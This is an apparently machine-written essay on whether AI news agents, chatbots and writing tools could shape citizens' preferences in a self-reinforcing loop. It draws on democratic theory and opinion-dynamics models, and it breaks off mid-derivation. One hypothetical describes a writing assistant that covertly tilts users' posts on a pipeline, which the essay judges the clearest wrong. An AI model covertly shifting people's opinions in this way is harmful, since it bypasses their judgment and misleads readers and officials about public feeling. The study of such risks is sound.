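# How AI-shaped public knowledge could feed back into democratic preferences: the mechanism and the evidence

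## What the feedback claim says

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly select, summarise and write the information about public affairs that people get from news sites, social media and search engines. Several researchers have proposed that this could create a cycle in which AI systems change what citizens believe and want, and those changes then shape later AI systems and their output. If the cycle is real and strong, elections, opinion polls and public consultations, which are meant to register what people want, would partly register preferences that AI had helped to form. The proposal combines an old question in political theory about where citizens' preferences come from with a newer one in computer science about what happens when software learns from people it has already influenced.

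### A news outlet with almost no journalists

*AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* (Wihbey, 2024), a working paper on SSRN, imagines a region of the United States that has lost its newspapers. Entrepreneurs set up an AI news outlet there to cover the state capitol and dozens of surrounding towns. It has hardly any staff, perhaps just enough to check stories about the governor or a mayor. A software agent, which the owners have trained on every earlier story about the region, does the rest. It searches the web for news of government meetings, police activity, sports and weather, emails people for comment, and writes the stories. These are fairly reliable and a little dull. The owners have programmed the agent to avoid bias and to quote groups that seldom get a hearing.

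The setting is realistic. The News Machines newsletter article *Why OpenAI Cares About Your City Council Coverage* gives a 2025 count of 213 "news desert" counties in the United States and reports that about 50 million Americans have little or no local news. *Community News Is the Key* (Waldman, 2026) links the decline of local papers to more corruption, fewer candidates for office and less knowledgeable voters. This link is a correlation, but it suggests that even a dull outlet might do some good, which Wihbey concedes.

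He worries about what happens after the stories are published. The outlet's selection steers residents towards some matters and away from others, and residents respond. In a conversation that Hendrix (2024) published as *AI and Epistemic Risk*, he gave the example of a school board meeting. People read the coverage and turn up, approving or angry, and the agent then processes their reaction as fresh news. The information it receives from the community therefore partly reflects its own earlier output.

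The example contains four links, and a case for the loop needs evidence on each. In the exposure link, residents receive public knowledge, meaning what a population widely takes to be true and worth attention, through an AI system. In the influence link, what they receive changes their beliefs or preferences. A belief is a view of how things are, such as that the school district is short of money. A preference is a ranking of policies, parties or outcomes, such as favouring a higher school tax over larger classes, and it can shift because the person's beliefs or values shifted. The aggregation link combines many people's preferences into one result, such as a school board election, a poll, or the superintendent's impression of the mood in the room. In the return link, the changed opinion alters later AI systems.

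Public opinion can feed back into AI by two routes. On the data path, software uses records of people's reactions, such as minutes of the meeting, posts about it and clicks on the stories. On the political path, changed opinion leads officials to make different decisions about AI. Voters might elect a state legislator who wants to subsidise the outlet, or one who wants to make it liable for its errors. Wihbey focuses mostly on the data path and discusses government only briefly. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, covers the political path in more detail. They treat government as a cycle in which institutions take in citizens' demands, process them and report back, and they point out that AI safety depends on working institutions to decide what "safe" means. If AI erodes public consensus and the enforcement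 of rules, it also erodes the oversight of AI.

The data path can skip the aggregation link, since the outlet's agent can pick up an angry post without a vote. So there is a short loop, which might repeat daily, and a long one through elections and legislation, which might repeat once in several years. Evidence for the short loop is only weak evidence for the long one, because the short loop could run for a long time, and distort what people read, without changing who governs.

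### How the software takes in what people do

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers train such a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each step, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's very large set of internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the word that actually came next. After enough steps, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Along with grammar and facts, it has learned which opinions usually go together and which subjects usually get attention.

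In a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly. Raters, who are often paid, compare or score sample answers. Developers use these ratings to build a reward function, which estimates how a rater would judge a new answer, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well on that estimate. Raters' own views influence their ratings, so this is a second way for public opinion to enter the model.

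Neither stage supplies the latest news, so many chatbots now search the web when a user asks a question, copy passages from the pages into the model's input, and generate an answer from them. This process doesn't change the model's numbers. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 on 2,100 questions about same-day BBC reporting. Such a test would make little sense for models that could draw only on their training text.

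Recommender systems rank posts, videos or articles for each user, usually by how likely that user is to click, watch or share, and they learn from the clicks that follow. Wihbey (2025) notes in *Governing Babel* that TikTok, Instagram and YouTube pick new videos based on a user's history of engagement. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) write in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that recommenders fit each user separately, while developers tune language models mostly to all their users together. A language model could therefore narrow a whole population's views in the same direction, whereas a recommender that narrowed people's views might do so in many different directions.

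The data path therefore works at several speeds. A click can change a feed almost at once. A page about the school board meeting can turn up in a chatbot's answer as soon as a search engine lists it. The same page affects the model's weights only when developers next train on new text.

### Preferences that nobody has expressed yet

Wihbey argues that a model's training text is a record of the past, and that democratic politics depends largely on things the record lacks. People know more than they can put into words. They hide views that seem unpopular until they see others voice them. They get almost all their knowledge through other people. Their sense of whether a rule is fair often arises on the spot, from an event and the emotion or imagination that goes with it, and they work out some of their views only by reasoning together in groups. Adding more old text can't supply judgments that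 people have not yet made. Wihbey calls the use of a model's old knowledge on current public questions "epistemic anachronism" (epistemic means to do with knowledge).

His example in the conversation with Hendrix is Barack Obama in 2006. A model that had learned from earlier American elections might well have judged that Obama was not a viable candidate for president, but he won two years later. The record that models learn from is also unbalanced, as well as old. Elise Silva, a University of Pittsburgh researcher who took part in the same conversation, said women wrote perhaps 26% of the training text for earlier ChatGPT models, but warned that the figure was very hard to estimate.

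Some philosophers have used the term. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, lists epistemic anachronism among the risks that language models pose to truth. He argues that such risks undermine the knowledge on which democracy depends, especially under theories that go beyond a minimalist view of democracy. On a minimalist view, voters need only be able to remove a bad government, so how they formed their opinions matters less.

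A gap in a model's knowledge does little harm while people have other ways of hearing one another, but Wihbey thinks it becomes dangerous when AI mediates public discussion. He accepts that AI could give citizens better answers about taxes or an illness than they could find themselves. But as models come to choose and frame stories and moderate arguments, new views may fail to surface because the software that selects what gets attention relies on older ones.

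Content moderation is the second of his domains, after journalism. (The third is polling, where AI-generated answers might stand in for those of real people.) When an argument about immigration gets heated and a reply breaks a platform's rules, the platform typically removes the reply, ranks it lower or labels it. He imagines company chatbots, or "chatmods", that enter the thread to warn, mediate or correct. They might keep hate speech in check faster and on a larger scale than human moderators can. But people who watch users argue also learn what others think, how they defend it and which norms they will stand up for, and they lose this when a bot ends the argument early. In *Can AI-generated content be a threat to democracy?*, an article on the news site of his university, Northeastern, he adds that a moderator with outdated training data might delete too much.

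Wihbey's remark about hidden views makes the worry more plausible. If people speak up only after seeing others do so, removing the first few voices could keep a widely shared opinion hidden. But the survey evidence he offers is about attitudes to chatmods, not their effects. He reports a 2023 survey in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada in which about half the respondents in each country said they would accept company chatbots starting public conversations with apparent rule-breakers. More than 80% worried that the bots would misread context, spoil the experience of connecting with other people or make flawed decisions.

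He fears the feedback could end in capture, or lock-in, where a belief or value dominates and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it. Citizens would get their ideas of what is true and interesting from models, the models would draw on what those citizens then wrote and did, and this loop would keep reinforcing old ideas.

The claim that AI models are anachronistic is in tension with the claim that they create a feedback loop. A model that never updates is as anachronistic as possible, but people's reactions never reach it, so it exerts a steady pull towards the past instead of creating a loop. A model that updates daily closes the loop quickly, but it also picks up new opinions quickly, which weakens the charge of anachronism. Lock-in requires a system that takes in people's reactions but misses what is new in them. This could happen if software trained on old stories keeps ranking today's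 events by old standards of what is news. Web search therefore only partly answers the objection. It supplies new facts, but training still heavily influences which ones the model mentions.

Human ratings may not close the gap either. Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, argue that generative AI builds the majority's way of knowing into the infrastructure of knowledge, and that the techniques for making models safe and fair change a model's output but not its underlying knowledge. Wihbey is less absolute. He told Hendrix that human feedback seems to improve the models quite a bit but that some gaps will always remain, and added that he is not a technical expert. Every newspaper has gaps too, so the importance of these gaps depends largely on their size and on whether people have other sources, neither of which he estimates.

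Wihbey also answers the most obvious objection too quickly, which is that human journalists recycle familiar framings too. He calls this largely beside the point because his question is whether machines are in line with human values. But journalists also report on reactions to their own stories, and if the press has always run a similar loop, we need to know what AI adds to it. Two plausible answers are speed and scale, since one model can serve many outlets.

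His remedy is "epistemic modesty". He wants developers to build models that present their judgments as incomplete, and he wants AI news to look and sound different from human news rather than imitate a confident anchor. He also wants societies to protect a zone where people form views and meet one another without AI steering them. Modest presentation would act on the influence link by giving people less reason to defer to AI. The protected zone would act on the return link by preserving some opinion that AI had not influenced. How to build either is an open question. When the conversation with Hendrix turned to how AI might present itself as something other than a human expert, he said he did not know what that meant concretely.

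In his later book, Wihbey instead describes epistemic risk chiefly as the danger that bad actors will use AI to degrade the information environment and that later models will train on the degraded material. He is more hopeful that AI can help moderators, and he wants ranking algorithms to favour professional news and other reliable sources. Such ranking might well improve the training text, but it would also give software more power over what deserves attention, a power that troubled him in 2024.

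### When AI is aligned with itself

The 2024 paper also draws a conclusion about alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human values. Developers adjust a system's behaviour to fit people's values. If the system also changes those values, a good fit no longer shows that the system followed them, because the values may have moved toward the system instead. Wihbey describes this as AI aligning with itself. He makes the same point about mechanism design, the study of rules for turning individual preferences into collective decisions. Even a well-designed rule produces a result that means little if AI has largely supplied the preferences.

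Both projects therefore depend on what he calls "organic" cognition, thinking that machines have not substantially shaped. The argument doesn't require wholly untouched preferences, which may never have existed, but it does need a threshold for how much influence is too much, and the only one given is the word "substantially". For small effects, incoherence seems the wrong description. If AI coverage moved support for a school tax from 50% to 52%, a system that developers had fitted to public opinion would be two points off, and somebody could in principle estimate the error and correct for it. Fitting a system to public opinion would become incoherent only if most of that opinion came from the system itself.

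Qiu and colleagues describe the feedback loop more precisely. Developers treat human ratings as an independent source of truth, although the raters may have taken some of their views from earlier models. Users also assume the model is independent of them, although it was trained on what people like them wrote and preferred. Each side takes the other's agreement as new evidence, so the same opinion is counted twice. Developers could probably reduce this error, for instance by comparing the ratings of heavy chatbot users with those of people who seldom use one.

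Vocabulary would be harder to check in this way. *Technohybridism* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests that if users and institutions adopt the wording and distinctions that machines supply, their standards for judging claims may no longer be entirely independent of the machines. Alignment work can itself contribute to the influence link. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that safety filters and training for user satisfaction can narrow the range of opinion or harden views that users already hold.

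### Influence, return and amplification

In Hendrix's simple version of the loop, drawn from Wihbey, AI conditions people to believe something, they behave and communicate accordingly, and their behaviour goes back into the model. Accounts of this kind tend to treat three claims as one, though each can be true when the next is false: that AI influences opinion, that the influence returns to AI, and that its return makes the original change larger.

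Suppose the imagined outlet runs a story about late school buses, and the story influences forty extra people to come to the next board meeting. When the agent reports that turnout, the influence has returned to the coverage and the loop is complete. The effect still dies down if the report brings ten extra people the month after, and two or three the month after that. It is amplified only if each round of coverage brings a larger extra crowd than the round before. The loop gain, which is the share of a change that comes back after a full turn of the loop, determines whether the effect shrinks or grows.

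Much of the research concerns the claim about influence, which has also drawn some firm doubts. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a political science preprint, predicts that most people will go on consuming relatively little political news, that durable change in public opinion at scale will remain difficult, and that AI will mostly reinforce existing patterns. That reinforcement is close to what Wihbey fears, so the preprint's argument is a reason to doubt sudden swings in opinion, but not stagnation.

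Researchers have mostly studied AI's effect on people and neglected people's effect on AI in return, as Qiu and colleagues observed in 2025. AI companies do appear to need fresh human reporting. News Machines cites a journalist who says some of them already pay news organisations to protect the supply of information their models depend on. This shows that public text flows into AI, but not that the text carries opinions AI has changed.

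Amplification is the strongest claim, and writers often imply it by using words such as "spiral" or "lock-in". In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) name feedback loops, manipulation and the habit of leaving one's thinking to machines as the three main ways AI could damage a society's capacity to form accurate beliefs. They say feedback loops already make ideas more uniform. But uniformity is weak evidence for a loop, because the ideas of millions of people who consult the same model could grow more alike even if nothing they said was fed back into it.

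Wihbey has since co-authored a position paper with He, Qiu and colleagues (2025), *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, that comes closer to the stronger claim. They describe AI as a producer, mediator and receiver of information, and argue that hidden influences in the way developers build AI could lead to dangerous outcomes when social dynamics amplify them, though early action may reverse this. Qiu and colleagues, for their part, name forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and abilities that models acquire independently of human opinion, but leave open how these forces interact with the loop. Only measurement can settle that question. Wihbey's working paper is conceptual and normative, and contains no estimate of how far AI shifts opinion, how much of the shift returns to later systems, or whether the shift then grows.

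## When shaping preferences is a democratic wrong

Even if someone measured the loop and found it strong, that would not show that anyone had been wronged. Wihbey's charge assumes that people start with "organic" preferences for AI to corrupt. In *The constitution of deliberative democracy*, Nino asks whether democracy is valuable because it can transform people's preferences or because it leaves them untouched. If it is valuable because it can transform them, then changing minds is part of democracy's purpose, and a complaint against AI has to be about how AI changes them.

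### Preferences that nobody forms alone

Doubts about organic preferences are at least a century old. Lippmann (1922), in *The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads*, describes an island where a few English, French and German residents lived in 1914. It had no telegraph cable, and a mail steamer came every sixty days. When the steamer arrived in mid-September, the residents learned that their countries had been at war for over six weeks, while they had gone on treating one another as friends. Lippmann, an American journalist, thought most people are in roughly this position most of the time. They respond to a picture of the world, which he called a pseudo-environment, but their actions affect the real one. The picture can be accurate, and everyone needs one because the world is too big to know directly.

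He also describes a debate in the United States Senate in September 1919, after senators read in the *Washington Post* that American marines had landed on the Dalmatian coast, apparently under British orders. The first to speak demanded an investigation. Half a minute later another asked what would have happened if marines had died, and soon both parties were arguing as if the report were true, each reaching the conclusion about the League of Nations that suited it. An official report a few days later showed that the Italian government had asked for the landing. The story probably changed no senator's values, but believing it was enough to lead senators to make new demands.

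In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote that people have definite wills about things they deal with themselves, such as their work, their household and to some extent their town, because experience corrects them. Little corrects them on national and foreign affairs, he argued, so organised groups can create the popular will there much as advertisers create demand. He called this manufactured will "the product and not the motive power of the political process". He thought politicians mostly escape a check that advertisers face. Smokers find out what a bad cigarette is like and eventually stop buying it, however pretty the girl on the poster. Voters can seldom try out a policy so easily and then change their minds.

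In a footnote, though, he weakens the distinction considerably. He concedes that genuine wills are also products of the environment, which includes past propaganda. By "genuine" he means only that the will exists at a given moment independently of attempts to manufacture it, and he admits that the line is hard to draw and won't serve every purpose. This is probably the most defensible reading of "organic". A preference would count as organic if people held it before the influence in question began, whatever had produced it. Researchers could apply this definition by, for instance, surveying a town before and after an AI news outlet opens. But on this reading, opinions that the outlet planted ten years ago would count as genuine too.

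The American philosopher John Dewey thought the individual with ready-made wants was a fiction. Ancient Athenians did not want Sunday newspapers or motor cars, he wrote in 1927, and whether a community wants education or ignorance depends on what its common life regularly offers and values. Theorists now call such preferences endogenous, meaning that the system that should respond to them has partly formed them. If Dewey was right, nearly all political preferences are endogenous, and were long before computers. Influencing preferences therefore can't be a democratic wrong in itself, because every schoolteacher and every campaign would then commit it.

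### Changing minds in public

Lippmann and Dewey agreed on much of this but disagreed about the remedy. Lippmann wanted an independent body of experts to explain the unseen facts to decision-makers, because he thought it an unworkable fiction that every citizen must hold a competent opinion on every public matter. Dewey accepted that inquiry is work for experts but thought that experts who stop hearing from the public lose sight of the needs they serve. In his example, the person who wears the shoe knows where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows better how to mend it. He also borrowed from the politician Samuel Tilden the idea that how a majority becomes a majority matters more than the fact that it is one.

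Deliberative democrats later built a theory of legitimacy on a similar idea. The French political theorist Bernard Manin argued in 1987 that a decision's legitimacy comes from the process in which people form their will, not from a will they already had. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas set out what this process requires. *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* (Grabina, 2023) summarises his conditions as open debate, equal status for citizens, an independent press, free circulation of information and a plurality of views, which let people test claims to truth. On this view, people ought to change their minds in public discussion, and a preference that has never been challenged has less authority than one that has.

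In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. For example, models should not stand in for citizens by predicting their choices. Some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, they argue, so automating them loses something even when the outcome is the same. They are more hopeful about using language models in the informal public sphere, where people seek information, form groups and hold leaders to account. This distinction is reasonable if the danger is that software will replace votes. It offers less protection against a feedback loop between AI-shaped knowledge and preferences, because most preferences form in the informal public sphere.

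Politicians also help to form the preferences they answer to, which complicates the deliberative picture. *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (Disch, 2011) describes a "dilemma of democratic competence": researchers expect governments to respond to what citizens want, but find that what citizens want depends on the context. Disch blames this expectation rather than citizens' incompetence. In a later book, discussed in Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?* (2022), she traces that expectation to a hidden assumption that people's preferences are fixed before they encounter politics. Schumpeter had made a similar point, writing that a group such as the unemployed may share a wish for decades without political effect until a leader organises it and puts it in a programme.

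Representatives should therefore respond to interests that they help to create. *Constituency Deliberation* (2015) calls this the constituency paradox. Deliberative theorists try to resolve it by singling out the representatives who educate their constituents, while Disch looks at the whole system. She judges legitimacy by what she calls reflexivity, which is roughly whether people can contest the claims others make on their behalf and whether the system takes up their objections. By this standard, a single misleading speech matters less than a system in which nobody can answer it.

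Her argument is a good reason to stop searching for untouched preferences, but it can be taken too far. If politics alone explains why a constituency exists, there is no independent standard for judging any account of its interests false. The argument also does less to excuse AI companies than it first seems to. A politician who persuades renters to see themselves as a voting bloc must face those renters at the next election, while the developer of a chatbot that has the same effect answers only to customers and perhaps regulators.

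### Four tests for wrongful influence

**Adaptive preferences.** In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, used the fox in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* to describe people who, without noticing it, stop wanting what they can't have. He contrasted them with people who deliberately train themselves to want what is within reach. When an arrangement has closed off an option, people's failure to ask for it is poor evidence that the arrangement suits them. If AI software never mentions a proposal for free school meals, residents may stop thinking of it as something a town could do, and their silence then looks like a good reason to keep leaving it out.

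One way to check is to restore the option and see whether people want it again. But a woman who failed to find work in the city might stay in her village, come to love it, and turn down a good city job ten years later. Her preference may have begun as sour grapes, yet it would be odd to tell her that it isn't hers. The test also misses wants that somebody has added, as when a campaign talks people into demanding a war, because no option was closed off and so there is none to restore.

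Steven Lukes, a British political theorist, argued in 1974 that the powerful can win open conflicts, keep issues off the agenda, and also shape what people want so that no conflict arises. He drew on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated, didn't do so until 1962. The company hardly needed to campaign against controls, because its reputation was enough to discourage people from raising the issue. Silence produced in this way isn't consent, even if the company didn't plan it.

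It is hard to say what people would otherwise have wanted. Almost nobody wants to breathe poison, and East Chicago offers at least a rough comparison with Gary. But a steelworker in Gary might have weighed clean air against his job and chosen the job. An outsider who insists that his real interest was clean air claims considerable authority over him, and may only be replacing one influence with another. Anti-smoking campaigns raise a different difficulty, because a powerful body sets out to change what people want and most of them are later glad that it did.

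**Bypassing a person's reasons.** The legal philosopher Joseph Raz observed that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and corrupts how the person decides. Some later writers stress that manipulation bypasses reasoning, others that it is hidden. Either way, the democratic argument is that a vote has authority because it expresses the voter's judgment, so influence that evades that judgment weakens the vote's authority over everyone else.

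Coeckelbergh uses the term epistemic agency for a person's control over their beliefs and over how they form and revise them. In Grabina's account, he sees two threats to it from AI. Fake news can do damage even when people believe none of it, because it can make them stop trusting their ability to tell what is true. Software that surrounds people with views like their own makes them less likely to revise a belief, until they do little more than repeat the group's views. This matters even on a thin view of democracy, since voters need to hear more than one side to choose. Coeckelbergh concedes that it is unclear how much control anyone has over their beliefs; nobody decides to believe that it is raining, for example. A workable standard would therefore have to be modest, requiring that people be able to find out what is influencing them and reconsider.

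Selective truth is the hard case for this test. A speaker who gives ten accurate facts, all on one side, appeals to reason but may still leave the listener less able to judge the question. Schumpeter called correct but selective information "an attempt to lie by speaking the truth". Emotional appeals pose the opposite problem. A photograph of a flooded street may change a voter's mind in a second, without any reasoning the voter could report, yet the flood is a good reason to want better drains.

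**Loss of competing sources.** Influence might be tolerable as long as rivals can reach the same people with a different account. Lippmann observed that political symbols are open to comparison and argument in ordinary times, but not in the middle of a war, when fear and hatred take over. Experiments give the idea some support. James Druckman reported in 2004 that the wording of a problem swayed people much less once they had seen the opposite wording or talked with people who had. Checking whether rivals can reach the same people is also practical, because it doesn't require knowing what voters are thinking or deciding what their real interests are.

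The competition test can't simply be a count of disagreements, however. Hardly any newspaper defends a flat earth, and readers are no worse off for it. The test should depend on whether a challenger with a decent case could get a hearing, and whether the existing sources would make the same mistakes. Even then, a choice among five dishonest parties could pass this test but few others. Schumpeter, who defined democracy as a competitive struggle for people's votes, declined to rule out unfair or fraudulent methods because he thought a definition that did so would fit no actual country.

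### A newspaper, a chatbot and a writing tool

Whether a partisan newspaper's influence is a democratic wrong depends heavily on what else people can read. Such a paper selects stories that help its party and tells readers how to vote. Most readers know its politics, and many buy it for that reason. They can't see what it leaves out, which is a real fault, but in a city with several papers, a rival can report it. The paper's influence there is ordinary mobilisation of the kind Disch describes. If the same paper had no competitor in a town where its owner also ran the only factory, and it never mentioned the factory's smoke, both Lukes's worry and the worry about competition would apply, even if its content were identical.

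The chatbot is a harder case. A voter who opposes a higher school tax asks what the money would pay for, gets accurate figures on leaking roofs and class sizes, and changes her mind. Taken alone, this conversation looks like the kind of learning that deliberative democrats hope for, because she had reasons and could check them and argue back. But suppose the answer left out that the district had wasted the last increase. Nobody would call a friend who left that out a threat to democracy, but if the same model omits it from its answers to everyone in the district, the omission may decide the election. The fault lies in an arrangement that gives one source's omissions too much weight, and it would be a stretch to say that the chatbot wronged this particular voter. Accurate answers are therefore not enough to make a chatbot's influence democratically acceptable, whatever experiments show about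 how well accurate and inaccurate claims persuade.

The third case is a writing assistant that people use to tidy up their posts. Without telling anyone, it makes each post about a planned pipeline slightly more favourable. Writers could notice, since they read the text before they send it, but few would be looking for such a small change. Their readers have no way to notice and take the posts for their neighbours' opinions, as does a council official who scrolls through them to gauge local feeling. Having several sides in the argument doesn't help much, because critics of the pipeline use the same tool.

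This seems the clearest wrong of the three, even though its effect on any one person could be the smallest. It bypasses people's judgment and distorts the evidence they would need to discover that. A notice in the tool would help the writers but not their readers. Developers who didn't intend the tilt are less to blame, unless they are told about it and leave it in.

The size of an effect is therefore a poor guide to whether it is a wrong, since an honest argument may swing an election and a hidden bias may sway hardly anyone. We could measure the loop gain to find out whether an influence grows, but we would still have to judge whether citizens have reason to resent that kind of influence.

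### What AI might change

Lippmann worried about newspapers, and Schumpeter about newspapers and radio. Anyone who thinks AI is different in kind has to point to something those media lacked.

AI's influence on preferences may be a democratic wrong because so few providers control it. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, warned in 2024 that even weak political biases in popular chatbots could significantly shift the distribution of beliefs among their users. But governments already recognise the problem of concentrated media power. Britain had a single television broadcaster until 1955, and democracies have used ownership limits and impartiality rules to deal with media power. Such rules might be harder to write for a chatbot, which produces a new answer each time.

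AI answers may also be correlated even when the companies behind them are independent. Ten apps that run on one model will tend to make the same mistakes, and so may ten models trained on much the same text, whereas ten editors will tend to make different ones. Newspapers that print the same agency report have a milder version of this problem. Agreement can also mean that the answer is right, and Summerfield and colleagues add that a model tuned for balance could show people a wider range of legitimate opinion than social media does. That partly answers the worry, but somebody still has to decide which opinions are legitimate, and Summerfield and colleagues report complaints that chatbots have treated aggressor and victim as equals. If many models treat the same opinions as legitimate, users may never learn that anyone disputes the selection.

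Privacy looks like a sharper break with the past. Rivals and scholars can read a newspaper and object to its slant, but only one person sees a given chatbot conversation, so nobody else can object to what it says. Conversations with friends and canvassers are private too, however. Users can also question a chatbot, which they can't do with a front page, and researchers can ask it the same question ten thousand times, which they couldn't do with a canvasser. These audits work well for typical answers, but less well for what a chatbot tells someone whose preferences it has been storing for a year.

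The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han suggest that privacy also matters because people mostly form political preferences in groups. Following Dewey, they describe a public as people who share a problem, recognise it and act on it together. Members' views shape the group's common understanding, which shapes the members in turn, and this feedback holds the public together. One of their examples is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes Muslim centres, churches, rural organisers and childcare providers. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some members were furious and others approved. The coalition's former director credits its survival to years of regular meetings in which members had practised negotiating their differences. The next year, it helped to pass a large package of social legislation.

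Publics could not exist without feedback between opinion and what shapes it, so this feedback is not a defect in itself. Farrell and Han are concerned with how AI may change it. A campaign that uses AI to send every subgroup its own appeal might win their votes without leaving behind a group that can hold together when interests clash. They think AI might equally help a divided group find common purpose, and they offer all this as a research agenda, not as a finding. A hundred residents who each change their minds in a private chat with a chatbot may end up with the same opinion, but unlike members of a coalition, they haven't met and have no practice in settling what to do when the next issue divides them.

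The most plausibly new feature of these systems is that they learn from their own audience. Editors and politicians respond to their audiences too, but an editor who chases sales usually has some idea of what the paper is doing and can defend it or feel ashamed of it. Software can learn which wording influences people without anyone at the company noticing. Disch's standard also requires a system to take up objections, but a program that predicts clicks may treat an angry click the same as a grateful one.

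Developers could address this by giving users a way to object that counts for more than a click, and by publishing what the system has learned to favour. Coeckelbergh doubts that companies will make these changes voluntarily when they profit from the present design, and he wants regulation to require them. A system that learns from its audience might also correct its errors faster than a newspaper. But it weakens the one workable definition of an "organic" preference, which is one that people held before the influence began. The longer the system runs and the more people use it, the harder it becomes to find people it hasn't influenced whose opinions could serve as a comparison.

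## What mathematical models show about amplification

A mathematical model can simulate the same population with and without AI, a comparison that is increasingly impossible to make in real populations. Four recent models do this for different parts of the proposed loop. They help identify what would have to be true for a small push from an AI system to produce a large change in opinion, but they can't establish how strong the loop is in an actual country.

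Three of the four models build on one that the statistician Morris DeGroot described in 1974, in which members of a group repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of the opinions around them. Under mild conditions, the group ends up in agreement if its members are all connected, at least through intermediaries. The models differ mainly in where they put the AI and in what, if anything, keeps people's opinions from following the average.

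### An AI editor between neighbours

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, model something close to the writing tool that tilts posts about a pipeline. Everyone has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), and everyone keeps some attachment to the innate opinion they began with. At each step a person's opinion becomes

λ × (innate opinion) + (1 − λ) × (average of neighbours' opinions, as altered by the AI).

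Here λ is a person's stubbornness, a number between 0 and 1, and neighbours are the people they pay attention to, some more than others. Without the AI, this is a model that sociologist Noah Friedkin and mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Researchers have since tested it on human groups.

In the simplest version, the AI turns an opinion x into

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν.

ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and m is the share of the original opinion that remains after editing. If m is 0.9 and ν is 0.67, a post at 0.47 comes out at 0.49, and a post at 0.87 comes out at 0.85. So the AI pulls posts towards ν from both sides, toning down strong support as well as opposition. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare it to an invisible neighbour whom everyone hears and who never changes their mind.

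The pull compounds because people respond to one another. A reader sees a slightly tilted post and moves a little. When she writes her own post, the AI tilts it again, from a starting point that has already moved. To measure this, the paper compares the settled shift in average opinion with the one-off bias, which is the change the AI would make by editing everybody's innate opinion once. The one-off bias is (1 − m) times the distance from the starting mean to ν. The settled shift is the one-off bias multiplied by

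(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

This formula holds if everyone is equally stubborn, all posts pass through the AI, and nobody has more total influence than anyone else (as when friends influence each other equally). The factor exceeds 1 only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. When m is 0.9, populations with λ below about 0.47 amplify the AI's bias, and more stubborn populations dampen it.

### One case worked through

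Suppose λ is 0.2, m is 0.9, ν is 0.67 and the population starts at a mean of 0.47, slightly against. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. The one-off bias is (1 − 0.9) × (0.67 − 0.47), or 0.02. People give 80% of their attention to the edited posts, so the first round raises the mean by 0.016, to 0.486. In the next round, 72% of that rise remains (0.8 × 0.9) and the AI adds another 0.016, which takes the mean to about 0.498. Each further rise is 72% of the one before, so the total rise is 0.016/(1 − 0.72), or about 0.057. The mean settles at about 0.527, and the network has multiplied the one-off bias by nearly 2.9.

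The settled shift depends heavily on stubbornness (λ). It would be about 0.095 if λ were 0.1, but about 0.018, less than the one-off bias, if λ were 0.5. The mean can never pass the AI's neutral point, ν, because people only average innate opinions with a pull towards ν.

The mean has also crossed the midpoint, but this may not be politically important. If 53 people in a hundred were at 0.40 and the other 47 at 0.67, the mean would be 0.527 and most people would still be against. The model covers only average opinion, and whether a shift in the average changes a vote depends on how many people were near the midpoint.

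Tsirtsis and colleagues then drop most of the simplifying assumptions in a simulation of about 80,000 users joined by 1.7 million follower links from a real Twitter network. They vary people's stubbornness and replace the straight-line formula with a curve estimated from how one of Google's Gemma models edited human-written posts. For abortion, they compare a population in which 60% of users let the AI edit their posts with one in which nobody does. The long-run average opinion shifts in the direction of the AI's bias in every setting, by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift is largest when opinion is almost evenly split and the AI favours the smaller side. Simulations on the Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

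The 8.9 figure is the top of a range. It is also a ratio, so it can be large even when the shift is modest, if the one-off bias is tiny. In the linear version, the factor can never exceed (1 − λ)/λ, so a factor of 8.9 would require people to give about 90% of the weight to what others post. That might describe how someone forms a view on a subject they have never thought about, but it seems much too high for abortion, on which many people have held the same view for decades.

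The AI in the model never changes, so all the amplification comes from people talking to one another. The model therefore covers the influence link but not the return link.

### Letting the AI learn

The following extension, which isn't in the paper, adds a return link to the worked case. Suppose developers wait until opinion has settled and then retrain the AI on what people now write. The AI's new neutral point is the current mean plus a fixed offset of 0.2. The offset represents any tilt that survives retraining, such as one caused by the tastes of the people who rate the model's answers, or by a kind of source that is always overrepresented in the training text.

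For any given neutral point, the settled mean lies a fixed fraction of the way from the starting mean to ν. That fraction is

g = (1 − λ)(1 − m) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)),

which in this case is 0.08/0.28, or about 0.286. If the mean rises by one point, retraining raises the neutral point by one point, and this in turn raises the next settled mean by 0.286 of a point. So g is the loop gain, the share of a change in opinion that comes back after one full turn.

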